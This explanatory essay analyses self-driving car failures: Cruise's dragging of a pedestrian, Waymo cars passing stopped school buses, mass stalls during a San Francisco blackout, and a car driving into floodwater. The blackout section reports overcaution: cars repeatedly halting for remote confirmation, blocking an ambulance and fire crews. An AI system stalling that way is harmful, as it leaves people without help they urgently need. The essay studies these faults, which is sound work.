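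When Uber simulated the Tempe crash with software from September 2018, the simulated car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg. Uber ran this test itself, on a crash it already knew about. Still, keeping an object's past positions should help just as much with someone pushing a pram or a shopping trolley, so one repair can cover many kinds of situation if it fixes their shared cause.

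### San Francisco: a pedestrian thrown into the car's path

After its crash, Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review how it had dealt with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. It filed both firms' findings with California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024). Exponent relied on data supplied by Cruise, but its conclusions are unflattering to the company.

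On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light to cross Market Street. When the light turned green, both set off across the junction. On the far side, a woman was crossing against the pedestrian signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking, carried her on its bonnet and roof, and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, 2.9 seconds after the Nissan had.

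Cruise's software tracked the woman correctly until the Nissan hit her. Its predicted paths for her and the Nissan showed a possible collision. But it compared those paths only with the car's route, and didn't account for the possibility that a collision between them could send her into the car's lane. As she tumbled, the software kept losing track of her. It started braking only 0.25 seconds before contact, when it detected something in the way.

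Exponent concluded that a reasonable driver probably couldn't have avoided hitting her either. Drivers typically take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and stopping from that speed takes just over a second more. Even a driver who started to react at the moment of the first collision would not have stopped in time, although a quick one might have hit her at a much lower speed.

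A computer could have reacted faster. According to Exponent, the car could have narrowly avoided the woman if it had sent a braking command 0.78 seconds before contact, when she landed in its lane. It braked about half a second too late. Fast reactions are supposed to be one of an ADS's main advantages over people, but they didn't help here because the software had lost track of her.

The comparison with human drivers also depends on whether it includes the seconds before the Nissan hit the woman. She had stepped into the road about five seconds earlier. An unusually careful driver in the next lane might have noticed her standing in front of a car that wasn't slowing down, and slowed early enough to avoid hitting her. Exponent says the Cruise car's failure to anticipate that she might end up in its lane contributed to the crash, but it also thinks reasonable drivers might have missed the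 danger. A driver who was attentive but not unusually careful probably would have hit her too.

### Why the Cruise car dragged her

Human drivers have a much clearer advantage in handling what happened next. After a collision, Cruise's software chose how to stop based on how serious the collision seemed. It made an emergency stop and stayed there after some collisions, and after others it pulled over to the outermost lane to reach a minimal risk condition away from traffic.

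To choose between them, the system had to work out which part of the car had hit something, based on where it had last tracked the object. Just before contact, the woman was lying face down in front of the car, almost entirely hidden from the lidar sensors used for this tracking. They could detect only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The system therefore located her at the side of the car and treated a frontal collision as a side collision, which called for pulling over.

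Even so, the car shouldn't have needed to move, because it was already in the outermost lane. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software didn't treat the spot as a suitable place to stop.

The car stopped about 1.8 seconds after hitting the woman, then set off again less than a tenth of a second later. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) and reached 7.7 mph. It stopped again only because one wheel was no longer turning in step with the others, which the software registered as a malfunction. All this time, a camera on the left side of the car showed her feet and lower legs. The software detected the legs briefly but never identified or tracked them.

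Remote assistance didn't prevent the second movement. According to interview notes that Quinn Emanuel couldn't verify, one remote operator saw the woman thrown onto the car and heard the bumps, and another saw that the car was already pulling over. The movement lasted about seven seconds, which left very little time for a remote operator to understand the scene and respond.

Exponent concluded that an alert driver would have known there had been an impact and wouldn't have driven on without checking. That takes only a simple causal inference. A person was in front of the car, there was a bump, and now she is nowhere to be seen, so she may be underneath. The driver doesn't need to know exactly which part of the car hit her. (The Nissan's driver fled the scene, but that was a failure of responsibility more than of understanding.)

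The changing labels were central to the failure in Tempe, but in San Francisco they made no difference to the decision to pull over, because Cruise's system treated everything it hit that wasn't a vehicle as a pedestrian. The system was wrong about where the woman was, and it had no way to track a person who had disappeared under the car. A similar problem with people out of view appears in later incidents involving police officers.

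Some of the causes were still ordinary faults. Engineers can correct a map or program a car to stay where it is after hitting a person, and either change might have prevented the dragging without giving the car any deeper understanding. But staying still isn't always safe, and a driver who works out where the injured person is can tell when moving would make things worse. A lack of understanding therefore explains more of this crash than of the one in Tempe.

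The situation was also much rarer. According to Quinn Emanuel, it was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in more than five million miles of driving. Engineers therefore had no earlier pedestrian injury in the fleet's record from which to learn how the car would behave.

### What changed at Cruise

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the company hadn't told the department about the dragging. More than 100 employees knew about it before the first meetings with regulators. In those meetings, staff tried to play the full video over poor internet connections and waited for questions instead of explaining what had happened. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that staff meant to mislead anyone, but it blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

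The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine other executives, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise then cut its workforce by 24%, Koopman (2024) reports in a safety analysis of the crash.

Cruise paused its driverless service everywhere and filed a software recall covering 950 vehicles. It said the new software would have kept the car still on 2 October. But the old software could also make an emergency stop and keep the car there, and it didn't because it calculated the woman's position incorrectly. Unless the new software keeps the car still after every collision with a person, it still has to locate someone the sensors can barely detect.

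## Waymo and stopped school buses, 2025 and 2026

All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. The stop arm is a small stop sign that swings out from the driver's side of the bus while children get on or off. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly drove past buses showing these signals, often after stopping first. On 10 December 2025, Waymo filed recall 25E084, covering 3,067 vehicles.

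In the Tempe and San Francisco crashes, the software failed to track a person. Waymo says that in the school bus incidents, its software identified the buses correctly but applied the wrong rule.

### Why the cars moved off again

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the problem to a conflict between two rules the ADS was designed to follow. It had to stop for a school bus with active signals and stay there, but it also had to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. Each rule makes sense separately. For example, a car blocking a city bus that is trying to leave its stop should get out of the way.

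The rule about stopping for school buses can clash with the rule about priority vehicles. Suppose, as an invented example, that a Waymo car meets an oncoming school bus on a narrow street. The bus stops, flashes its lights and extends its stop arm, so the car stops too. If the software then predicts that the bus is about to move forward, it may determine that the car is in the way. The rule about priority vehicles now calls for the car to move, and the software gives this more weight than staying put, so the car drives past the bus with the arm still out.

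Waymo's cars had followed the rule about priority vehicles for some time without this result. Then a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. With the new predictions, cars waiting at school buses sometimes determined that they were impeding the bus or another priority vehicle. In the first such event that Waymo knows of, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus's stop arm had folded back.

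Waymo's description of the fault implies that the car recognized the bus. The car had to recognize the bus and its signals to stop, and classify the bus as a priority vehicle to make way for it. More pictures of school buses in the training data therefore probably wouldn't have helped.

The long tail doesn't explain this fault very well either. A robotaxi fleet meets stopped school buses routinely, and nothing about the buses changed in September 2025. The software changed, and it now combined a changed prediction method with an older rule. Frequent software updates can create novel situations this way even when nothing unusual happens on the road.

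### What the stop arm is for

The stop arm holds back traffic because children may be about to cross the road, and the bus may hide them from approaching drivers. A driver who knows this also knows that the bus won't leave until the children are safely on board or out of the road, so a waiting car doesn't delay it. The driver doesn't have to decide whether stopping or making way for the bus is more important, because the purpose of making way is to let the bus move on, and it won't do that while the arm is out.

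A ranking can go wrong here because it compares the rules without the reasons behind them. Waymo's remedy was to correct the ranking. With the new software, a car is no longer supposed to put getting out of another vehicle's way above staying stationary for a school bus with active signals. (A wrong ranking of hazards also figured in Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes in 2026.)

The new order is right for the situation Waymo found, but other situations could need something different. Suppose an ambulance comes up behind a car that is waiting for a school bus. The car might have passed the bus to clear the road under the old ranking, but now it might stay where it is and block the ambulance. A driver who understands both rules might pull over towards the kerb without passing the bus, so that the ambulance can move up to where its own driver can watch for children. Or suppose the bus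 driver folds the arm back too early, while a slow child is still in the road. The signal now permits traffic to go, but a driver who knows it is meant to protect children still has a reason to wait.

There is still a good case for a fixed ranking. The law leaves drivers little room for judgement at a stopped school bus, and a car that always stays put protects children better than a driver who understands the rule and ignores it. Software could also behave correctly without representing the reason for the rule. If it reliably predicted that a bus with its arm out would stay still, it would never treat a waiting car as being in the way. Waymo's account suggests that the earlier prediction method largely had this effect, though perhaps by luck. If the software had represented the stop arm's purpose, the behaviour would have been less likely to break when engineers changed the predictions for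 other reasons.

Waymo reported no collisions related to the defect. It also said that a car's sensors and its ability to avoid pedestrians still worked fully while it drove past a bus. This reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because no sensor on the car can detect a child who is completely hidden behind the bus. The car has to anticipate someone who isn't yet visible, as drivers had to in Pradhan's experiments when a lorry was parked before a pedestrian crossing.

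### A different failure in Atlanta

Federal investigators at NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE25013, on 17 October 2025 after a media report about a Waymo car in Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car came out of a side street and approached the right side of a stopped bus. It paused, then steered right around the front corner of the bus, turned left across its front, and drove away down its left side.

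On the way, the car passed close to children getting off the bus. It also passed the crossing control arm, a bar that swings out from the front of a bus to keep children from walking too close to it. It passed the stop arm last, on the far side of the bus from the street where the car had started.

The Atlanta event and the first event in Waymo's recall filing both took place on 22 September, but the descriptions don't match well enough to treat them as the same event. Waymo found the event in its filing through its own monitoring and said the car slowed to 5 mph, whereas the Atlanta car stopped and then drove round the front of the bus. The same conflict of rules could have made the Atlanta car start moving again, but neither NHTSA nor Waymo attributes the event to it.

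Another possible explanation is that the car couldn't see the stop arm. While the car was in the side street, the body of the bus stood between it and the arm. A human driver in that position would probably have seen the stationary bus, the crossing arm and the children stepping down, and inferred that the stop arm was out. Missy Cummings's example of a half-hidden stop sign calls for the same kind of inference, except that the car's map can't help with a stop arm on a bus.

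Other evidence suggests that the recall didn't cover everything. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reported six passings in the city between May and 11 November 2025. A software release from August can't have caused any that happened in May. Waymo's engineers found the defect while investigating "increased rates" of cars passing buses, which implies that cars had passed buses before, though less often.

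In Austin, the school district's cameras recorded 19 passings from the start of term in August to 14 November. Waymo linked 12 citations to the recalled behaviour, all dated between 25 September and 14 November. The two districts had recorded 25 passings by then, so the defect may account for only about half of them. The comparison is loose, because some passings may not have led to a citation. Still, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the Austin district's transport, said that the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign and that some didn't stop at all. Stopping briefly and then going matches the recall filing well, but driving past without stopping or slowing down doesn't.

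### The fix of November 2025

Waymo decided on 30 October to send out the new software ahead of its usual schedule. It updated the fleet in stages between 5 and 17 November. The update included other improvements to how the cars behave around school buses.

Austin's school district soon concluded that the update wasn't working. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter sent to Waymo on 20 November, reported an average of 1.5 violations a week. Five of these happened after a 5 November letter in which, according to the district, Waymo gave assurances that software updates were in place. In one, a student crossed in front of a Waymo car, which then drove past the bus while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the streets when children were travelling to and from school, but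 Waymo refused.

Those five passings are weak evidence against the fix because the last happened on 14 November, three days before Waymo finished the update, so the cars may still have been running the old software. Passings after the update are stronger evidence. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas* described a video from 1 December in which a Waymo car passed a bus that was loading students. The bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, so the car had plenty of time to detect them.

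In early December, Hafezizadeh lent Waymo a parking lot and seven school buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars and ran tests for four hours. Waymo cars committed two or three more violations after that. The tests may have shown how well the cars recognized different buses and signals, but an empty lot doesn't reproduce the traffic that could lead a car to determine that it is in someone's way.

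By mid-January 2026, the Austin total had reached 24, up five in about two months. That is roughly 0.6 a week, compared with 1.5 a week in the autumn. The winter holidays account for part of the drop, and the numbers are small, so the update appears to have helped somewhat but not solved the problem. Koopman likewise writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall did not fully address the issue.

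On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed PE25013 and opened RQ26006, a recall query to examine whether Waymo's earlier fix was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, and it now wants to establish what caused them. NHTSA hasn't concluded that the fix failed, but if it does, it could ask for a new or wider recall.

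NHTSA treats the total number of incidents as confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes, so "most" is hard to interpret. Austin and Atlanta together recorded 25 passings before Waymo completed the update, and Austin recorded only five more by mid-January, so NHTSA has presumably counted many other incidents.

The periods before and after the fix also differ in length, and Waymo's fleet was growing. As a rough illustration, suppose the cars drove 2 million miles a week for the nine weeks from mid-September to mid-November 2025, then 4 million miles a week for 30 school weeks afterwards. That gives 18 million miles before the fix and 120 million after it. If the same number of incidents happened in each period, the rate per mile would have fallen by 85%. NHTSA's finding is therefore compatible with a large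 improvement. But if the conflict of rules had been the only cause and the new ranking had removed it, almost no incidents should have happened after November 2025. Either the remedy didn't fully work or other faults also caused incidents.

### A wrong answer from Michigan

One passing after the fix, in Austin on 12 January 2026, had a different immediate cause. Koopman attributes it to a remote assistant. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the sequence of events, based partly on video from the bus.

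At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through-lanes in each direction, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. While it waited, another vehicle went by on its right. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus, and so did the vehicle behind it. There was no crash.

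The NTSB's account doesn't mention any priority vehicle that the car might have been impeding. The corrected ranking wouldn't have stopped the car, because it applies only when the system takes the signals to be active, and the assistant's answer indicated that they weren't. Waymo had changed how the software weighs two rules, but a car could still pass a stopped bus if the system was wrong about the signals.

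The morning was clear and the bus's signals were on, yet the software's confidence was too low for it to decide without help. Poor recognition may not have been the fault behind the recall, but it appears to have been part of the problem here. The car responded sensibly at first by stopping and requesting help. The mistake came from the human assistant, who could be expected to know what a stop arm is for but also had to perceive the scene correctly. The NTSB hasn't yet explained why the assistant answered as they did.

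Before this happened, NHTSA had already seen that remote assistance might matter. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, it asked Waymo for the criteria by which either the car or an assistant may decide to proceed at a stopped school bus. The San Francisco power outage of December 2025 raised a separate problem, which is whether assistants can keep up when many cars need help at once.

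The NTSB is still investigating the Austin incidents and hasn't determined a probable cause. It has since added to its investigation another case of a Waymo vehicle passing a stopped school bus, on 25 March 2026, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*.

### How often people pass school buses

The other five vehicles that passed the bus on East Oltorf Street were ordinary passenger vehicles, and what their drivers did wasn't unusual for Austin. Hafezizadeh estimates that the district used to record 10,000 to 12,000 illegal passings a year. The district put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 and began fining the cars' owners, and the figure has since fallen to a little over 7,000, which is still about 13 per bus.

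Nearly all of these drivers must know what a school bus is and why it has a stop arm. Some don't notice the signals in time, and others presumably don't want to wait. Understanding a rule's purpose helps a driver apply it but doesn't ensure that the driver pays attention or obeys.

Austin's 7,000 illegal passings average about 194 a week over 36 school weeks. Waymo's cars made 1.5 a week in autumn 2025, less than 1% of that. Whether they did better or worse than people depends on how often they met a stopped bus. If they made up less than about 0.8% of the traffic meeting stopped buses, they passed illegally more often than the average driver. Their share of Austin's traffic may well have been below that level, because Waymo had roughly 3,000 cars spread across at least five metropolitan areas. A proper comparison needs the number of times Waymo's cars encountered a stopped school bus. NHTSA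 asked Waymo for this figure for each car, but the recall filing doesn't include it.

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said he believed the November updates had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses* (2025). The evidence from that winter doesn't settle whether he was right. Stronger evidence, if it holds up, is Waymo's statement in November 2026 that its cars had received no citations for passing school buses since March. That period would include the first months of the new school year in Austin, where cameras had recorded 19 passings over a similar period in 2025. But cars could have passed buses without being cited, especially in places where the buses have no cameras.

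People and fleets also respond differently to citations. Hafezizadeh attributes the fall in Austin's figures partly to fewer repeat offenders, so fines seem to change some drivers' behaviour. Most of those drivers already knew the rule and the fine mainly gave them a reason to follow it, so this isn't strong evidence that people learn better from a single example. Waymo's cars kept making the same mistake after several citations because a citation doesn't change the software, and engineers had to find the cause before they could fix it.

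Waymo's fleet was covering about 2 million miles a week in October 2025. If a typical driver covers 13,000 miles a year, that is about 150 years of driving every week, so it would be unfair to judge the fleet's 24 offenses as one driver's record. But the cars share their software, so a flaw can appear in all of them at once, as it did after the August release. A correction can also reach every car, and Waymo installed one across the fleet in twelve days. The school district has no comparable way to correct the thousands of people who drive past its stopped buses.

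## The San Francisco power outage of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, Fortune (2025) reported. Traffic signals went dark across much of the city, and many Waymo cars stood still at junctions and in traffic lanes when they should have driven on. This was the opposite of the error in the school bus incidents, where the cars failed to stay still.

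A dark traffic signal is a familiar problem. American drivers learn to treat it as a four-way stop, where everyone stops and then takes turns. Waymo programmed its cars to do the same, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

### Crossings and stops

The cars often followed the rule. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

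Waymo did not disclose the number of stops at first. At a conference held on 9 January by the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, the company admitted that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances" but withheld the figures, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) disclosed some of them in a filing to the commission. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the commission's definition of a stop that a car couldn't end without outside help.

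The 829 Waymo cars averaged almost two stops each, though some accounts mistook the number of stops for the number of stalled cars. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that Waymo's roadside staff and tow trucks retrieved 62 vehicles.

Waymo says that some of the stops happened away from dark signals, because of congestion or other drivers' erratic behaviour. Even if every stop had been at a dark signal, there would have been at most about 23 long stops for every 100 dark signals crossed. But the figures leave out stops of less than two minutes, which can also back up traffic. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026), which wants limits on robotaxi numbers, points out that Waymo didn't disclose how many requests its cars sent to remote assistance, how long the answers took, or how long the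 average stop lasted.

### Delays to ambulances and fire engines

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the police, fire and emergency departments, lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a stalled Waymo car blocked public transit, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

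Waymo cars also got in the way of three emergency responses:

- At about 2:20 p.m., firefighters arriving at the burning substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic, and had to move it to make room for other crews.
- An ambulance sent out at 5:14 p.m. met a stalled car on the way and arrived 40 minutes late.
- Shortly after 5:30 p.m., a car fully blocked Grant Avenue and held up a fire crew on its way to another fire. The city had already sent robotaxi companies a message to avoid the area.

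Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. During another emergency in June 2025, dispatchers had already made five calls without getting an effective response, and the mayor had to text the company.

The city says its dispatchers received about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day, most of them unrelated to driverless cars. It also says staff were too busy to record every incident, so there were probably more than they recorded. The city documented at least four cases in which first responders moved a stalled car, while Waymo knew of two.

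### How a safe habit created a queue

Waymo cars sometimes requested confirmation from remote assistance before crossing a junction with a dark traffic signal. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and says they worked during smaller outages. They caused little trouble in the first hours of this one. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual level, answers slowed, and some cars waited at junctions for a reply.

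An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose 20 assistants each take a minute to answer a request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. If 800 cars each reach a dark signal every four minutes, they make 200 crossings a minute. If the cars ask for confirmation at 5% of crossings, the assistants receive 10 requests a minute and can easily keep up.

Now suppose the streets become more chaotic and the cars ask at 15% of crossings. Thirty requests arrive each minute, ten more than the assistants can answer. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach the front of the queue. After an hour, it takes 30 minutes. In general, if *a* requests arrive per minute and staff can answer *s*, the wait after *t* minutes is

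(*a* − *s*) × *t* / *s*.

If *a* stays above *s*, even slightly, the wait grows without limit. The backlog also outlasts the surge. If requests fell back to 10 a minute after that hour, the assistants would need another hour to clear the 600 still waiting. This may be one reason the city received most of the reports between 6 and 8 p.m., even though Waymo had suspended its ride service at about 5:55. In addition, the cars already on the street still had to park or return to a depot, possibly through more dark junctions.

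The queue eventually stops growing because waiting cars don't send new requests. In the example, each moving car sends a request about once every 27 minutes. The queue levels off when 533 cars are still moving, because together they send the 20 requests a minute that staff can answer. The other 267 cars, a third of the fleet, are stopped in the road, and each waits about 13 minutes.

According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the stalled robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis. To clear such a jam, staff may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car's request separately.

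The queue can't explain why the car at the substation stopped, because the car was already in the way more than two hours before the surge in requests.

### When every car needs help at once

Remote assistance is affordable because cars usually need help at different times. As a made-up example, suppose a fleet sends an average of 100 requests every ten minutes, all for unrelated reasons. The total typically varies by about the square root of the average, or 10. It will rarely exceed 130, so the company needs about 30% spare capacity. For a fleet that averages 10,000 requests, the variation is only about 100, and 3% spare capacity gives similar protection.

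Under the square-root rule, a growing company seems to need a smaller and smaller share of spare capacity. The rule no longer applies in a blackout, when hundreds of cars may request help for the same reason within the same hour. The total number of requests can multiply, and a company that has cut its spare capacity to 3% will fall behind almost immediately.

At a city hearing in March 2026, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked how Waymo could justify relying on assistants in the Philippines during an emergency. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, said their location had made no difference. That is plausible because the length of the queue depends on how many assistants there are and how quickly they answer. Location matters more when a stopped car has to be moved, which only a separate response team based in the United States can do, according to The Star's *Waymo defends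 use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

This makes the outage unlike the crashes in Tempe and San Francisco or the school bus incidents, where a car misjudged what was in front of it. Waiting for confirmation at a dark junction may be sensible for one car, given what it can detect, but it causes harm when hundreds of others do the same. Testing one car at a dark signal, even thousands of times, wouldn't reveal this problem if an assistant were always free to answer.

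Waymo called the outage a "novel challenge". The city replied that widespread outages and earthquakes will happen, whatever companies call them, and that regulators should make companies plan for them. The city has the better argument, because a company can prepare for a blackout without knowing when it will happen. It knows how many cars and assistants it has, and can simulate what happens if half the cars request help within an hour. Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure" in Fortune's report.

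Waymo's decisions that evening support this description. It suspended rides almost an hour after requests surged. According to The Voice of San Francisco, its managers told the hearing that they hadn't cancelled trips immediately because their protocol was to get passengers safely to their destinations. They also said the utility's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic.

Still, the cars' caution was part of the problem. A stop that would have been harmless on a quiet street delayed a patient by 40 minutes when it blocked the ambulance's route. Cars that request human help less often would block fewer roads, but they would also enter more junctions without that help, and sometimes another driver will be speeding through.

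### How human drivers coped

Human drivers also struggled at the dark junctions. Police directed traffic by hand at some of them, and the city's emergency department advised residents to stay at home. The filings by Waymo and the city don't include a count of human drivers who failed to stop or yield, so they can't show whether people crossed more safely than Waymo's cars did. The taxi drivers' group repeats online reports of near misses between Waymo cars and human drivers, and of Waymo cars going through dark junctions without stopping. These second-hand reports don't establish who was at fault.

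Human drivers seem to have kept moving better than Waymo's cars did. Fortune described drivers swerving round Waymo cars that had stopped in the middle of junctions. Tesla (2026) told the state commission that its ride-hailing cars, which have human drivers, completed every trip that day. Tesla competes with Waymo and didn't say how many trips there were or how well the drivers yielded, but its statement is consistent with ordinary drivers being able to get through.

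A human driver at a junction where the traffic lights are out usually has nobody to ask for help. Most drivers stop, watch the other cars, edge forward and go when someone gives way. Some go out of turn, which is dangerous but rarely leaves a car standing for several minutes. Drivers also differ in how much uncertainty they will tolerate, so one driver's hesitation doesn't mean that hundreds of others will hesitate too. Waymo's cars share their software, so when one hesitates, others in similar situations are likely to do the same.

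Drivers can also use what they saw at earlier junctions. After passing three dark signals and a row of unlit shops, most people would conclude that the power is out across the neighbourhood and expect the next signal to be dark too. Waymo hasn't explained exactly what made its cars ask for confirmation, but its remedy suggests that they weren't making full use of this simple inference.

### What Waymo changed

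Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, and its cars use this information when they reach a dark signal. Jain told the March hearing that cars with this information don't need to request remote assistance (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). In the queueing example, reducing requests this way helps far more than adding a few assistants. If the share of crossings with a request fell from 15% to 5%, the original 20 assistants could cope.

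Waymo also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that staff can act before a long queue forms. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says the company gave hotline staff more training and began to sort problems by urgency. But Waymo wouldn't say how many extra staff it had hired for surges. It also wouldn't commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" messages directly into its software, a step that might have kept the car on Grant Avenue out of the fire crew's way.

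In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings said the outage showed the need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance. Waymo told the state commission that the outage raised no safety or reliability issue that needed new rules in the commission's current proceeding. A separate state law passed in 2024 required companies, by July 2026, to have a hotline on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. The hotline should make stalled cars easier to report, though someone still has to move them.

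The blackout setting handles only one of the events that could leave many cars uncertain at once. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* mentions that Waymo's cars disrupted traffic again during San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks in 2026, but doesn't explain why. An earthquake would be harder to handle because it could close streets as well as darken signals, and treating a dark signal as a four-way stop doesn't help with a blocked street.

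An earthquake could also cut the connection between the cars and the company. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the December outage knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic signals, although Waymo's account doesn't list the network failure among the causes of the stops. If the connection failed completely, staff couldn't tell the cars about the blackout or answer their requests. Each car would have to infer what had happened from its own sensors.

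## The flooded road in San Antonio, April 2026

On the night of 20 April 2026, during heavy rain in San Antonio, Texas, an empty Waymo car drove into floodwater on a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The water swept the car into Salado Creek. Nobody was hurt, but recovering the car took most of a day, according to Government Technology's *Waymo San Antonio Service Pause May Be Its Longest to Date*. Waymo then filed a software recall covering 3,791 vehicles.

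Unlike the cars that stalled in the San Francisco power outage, this one drove on when it should have stopped. Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed." According to the report, the defect is that cars on higher-speed roads may slow down but not stop for a flooded lane they might not be able to cross.

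Waymo left the report's cause field blank. In the school bus recall, it had at least explained which two rules conflicted.

### Why slowing down wasn't enough

The car's perception seems to have worked reasonably well. It distinguished the water from dry road or a puddle, and it had a label for water that might be too deep. But its response was to slow down, which was wrong for this hazard.

Slowing down does little about the main danger of deep water, which is that the car floats. It helps with most other hazards because the harm depends on speed. A car suffers less damage if it hits a pothole or a fallen branch at 10 mph than at 40 mph. Slowing down also helps in shallow water, where a fast car's tyres can ride up on the surface and lose their grip.

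By a rough calculation, a 2.2-tonne car with an underside of about 8 square metres, 17 cm off the road, would float in about 45 cm of water. Every 10 cm of water above the underside supports about 0.8 tonnes, so the car floats when the water is about 28 cm above its underside. The car's speed doesn't change these figures. A current can push the car sideways in water well below that depth, because the tyres lose grip as the water takes the weight off them.

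Slowing down was still a sensible first step, because it gave the car more time to examine the water. But the car also needed a way to decide what to do if it remained unsure. Suppose *p* is the probability that the water is too deep, *F* is the cost of driving into deep water, and *S* is the cost of stopping unnecessarily. Stopping is the better choice when

*p* × *F* > (1 − *p*) × *S*.

If driving into a flood is 1,000 times as bad as holding up traffic for a few minutes, the car should stop whenever *p* is above about 0.1%. For water that the system has already labelled as potentially impossible to cross, *p* should be well above that. The car was also empty, so it had no passenger to delay.

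The software may have had no adequate representation of *F*, so it registered a hazard but not that this hazard could carry the car away at any speed. Most people know that moving water lifts and pushes things, and they don't learn this from driving. Alternatively, the software may have represented the danger, but Waymo had set the threshold for stopping too high. The cause field is blank, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

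### Judging the depth of water

Drivers usually can't see the bottom of a flooded road either, but they can estimate the depth from objects whose height they know. A kerb is often about 15 cm high, so if it has disappeared, the water beside it is at least that deep. The wheels of a car ahead and the posts of road signs give similar clues. A branch drifting across the lane shows a current. If other drivers are turning back, they may have seen something that isn't visible from further away. A driver may also remember that it has rained all afternoon, or that the road dips towards a creek.

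Many of these clues are hard to see at night in heavy rain, the conditions in San Antonio. Neither Waymo nor the press accounts describe what human drivers did at the same spot, so we don't know whether a typical driver would have stopped.

Water is also difficult for a car's sensors. Calm water acts like a mirror when a lidar pulse strikes it at a shallow angle. If a lidar unit is 2 metres above the road, its beam meets water 40 metres ahead at an angle of about 3 degrees, and nearly three-quarters of the light reflects away from the car. Much of a radar signal can reflect away in the same way. A camera may pick up little except the reflection of the sky or street lamps, which can look much the same on wet tarmac as on a metre of water.

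Even a sensor that located the water's surface perfectly wouldn't measure the depth, which also depends on the height of the road underneath. If a detailed map included the road's height, the car could calculate the depth by subtracting that from the height of the water's surface. The car would need to locate the surface to within a few centimetres, and the calculation would be wrong if the flood had washed part of the road away. But such a map could give the car an advantage over a driver who had never used the road and didn't know about the dip.

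Waymo told Motor1 that its system is designed to distinguish puddles from flooded roads, using several kinds of sensor. According to Motor1, a car that detects flooding can also alert others nearby so that they can change their routes. Waymo's *Creating an all weather driver* (2025) describes drawing inferences from other road users when roads are blocked. That passage is about winter driving, though, and Waymo hasn't said whether its cars would treat drivers turning back from a flood as evidence of deep water.

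### Keeping the cars away from floods
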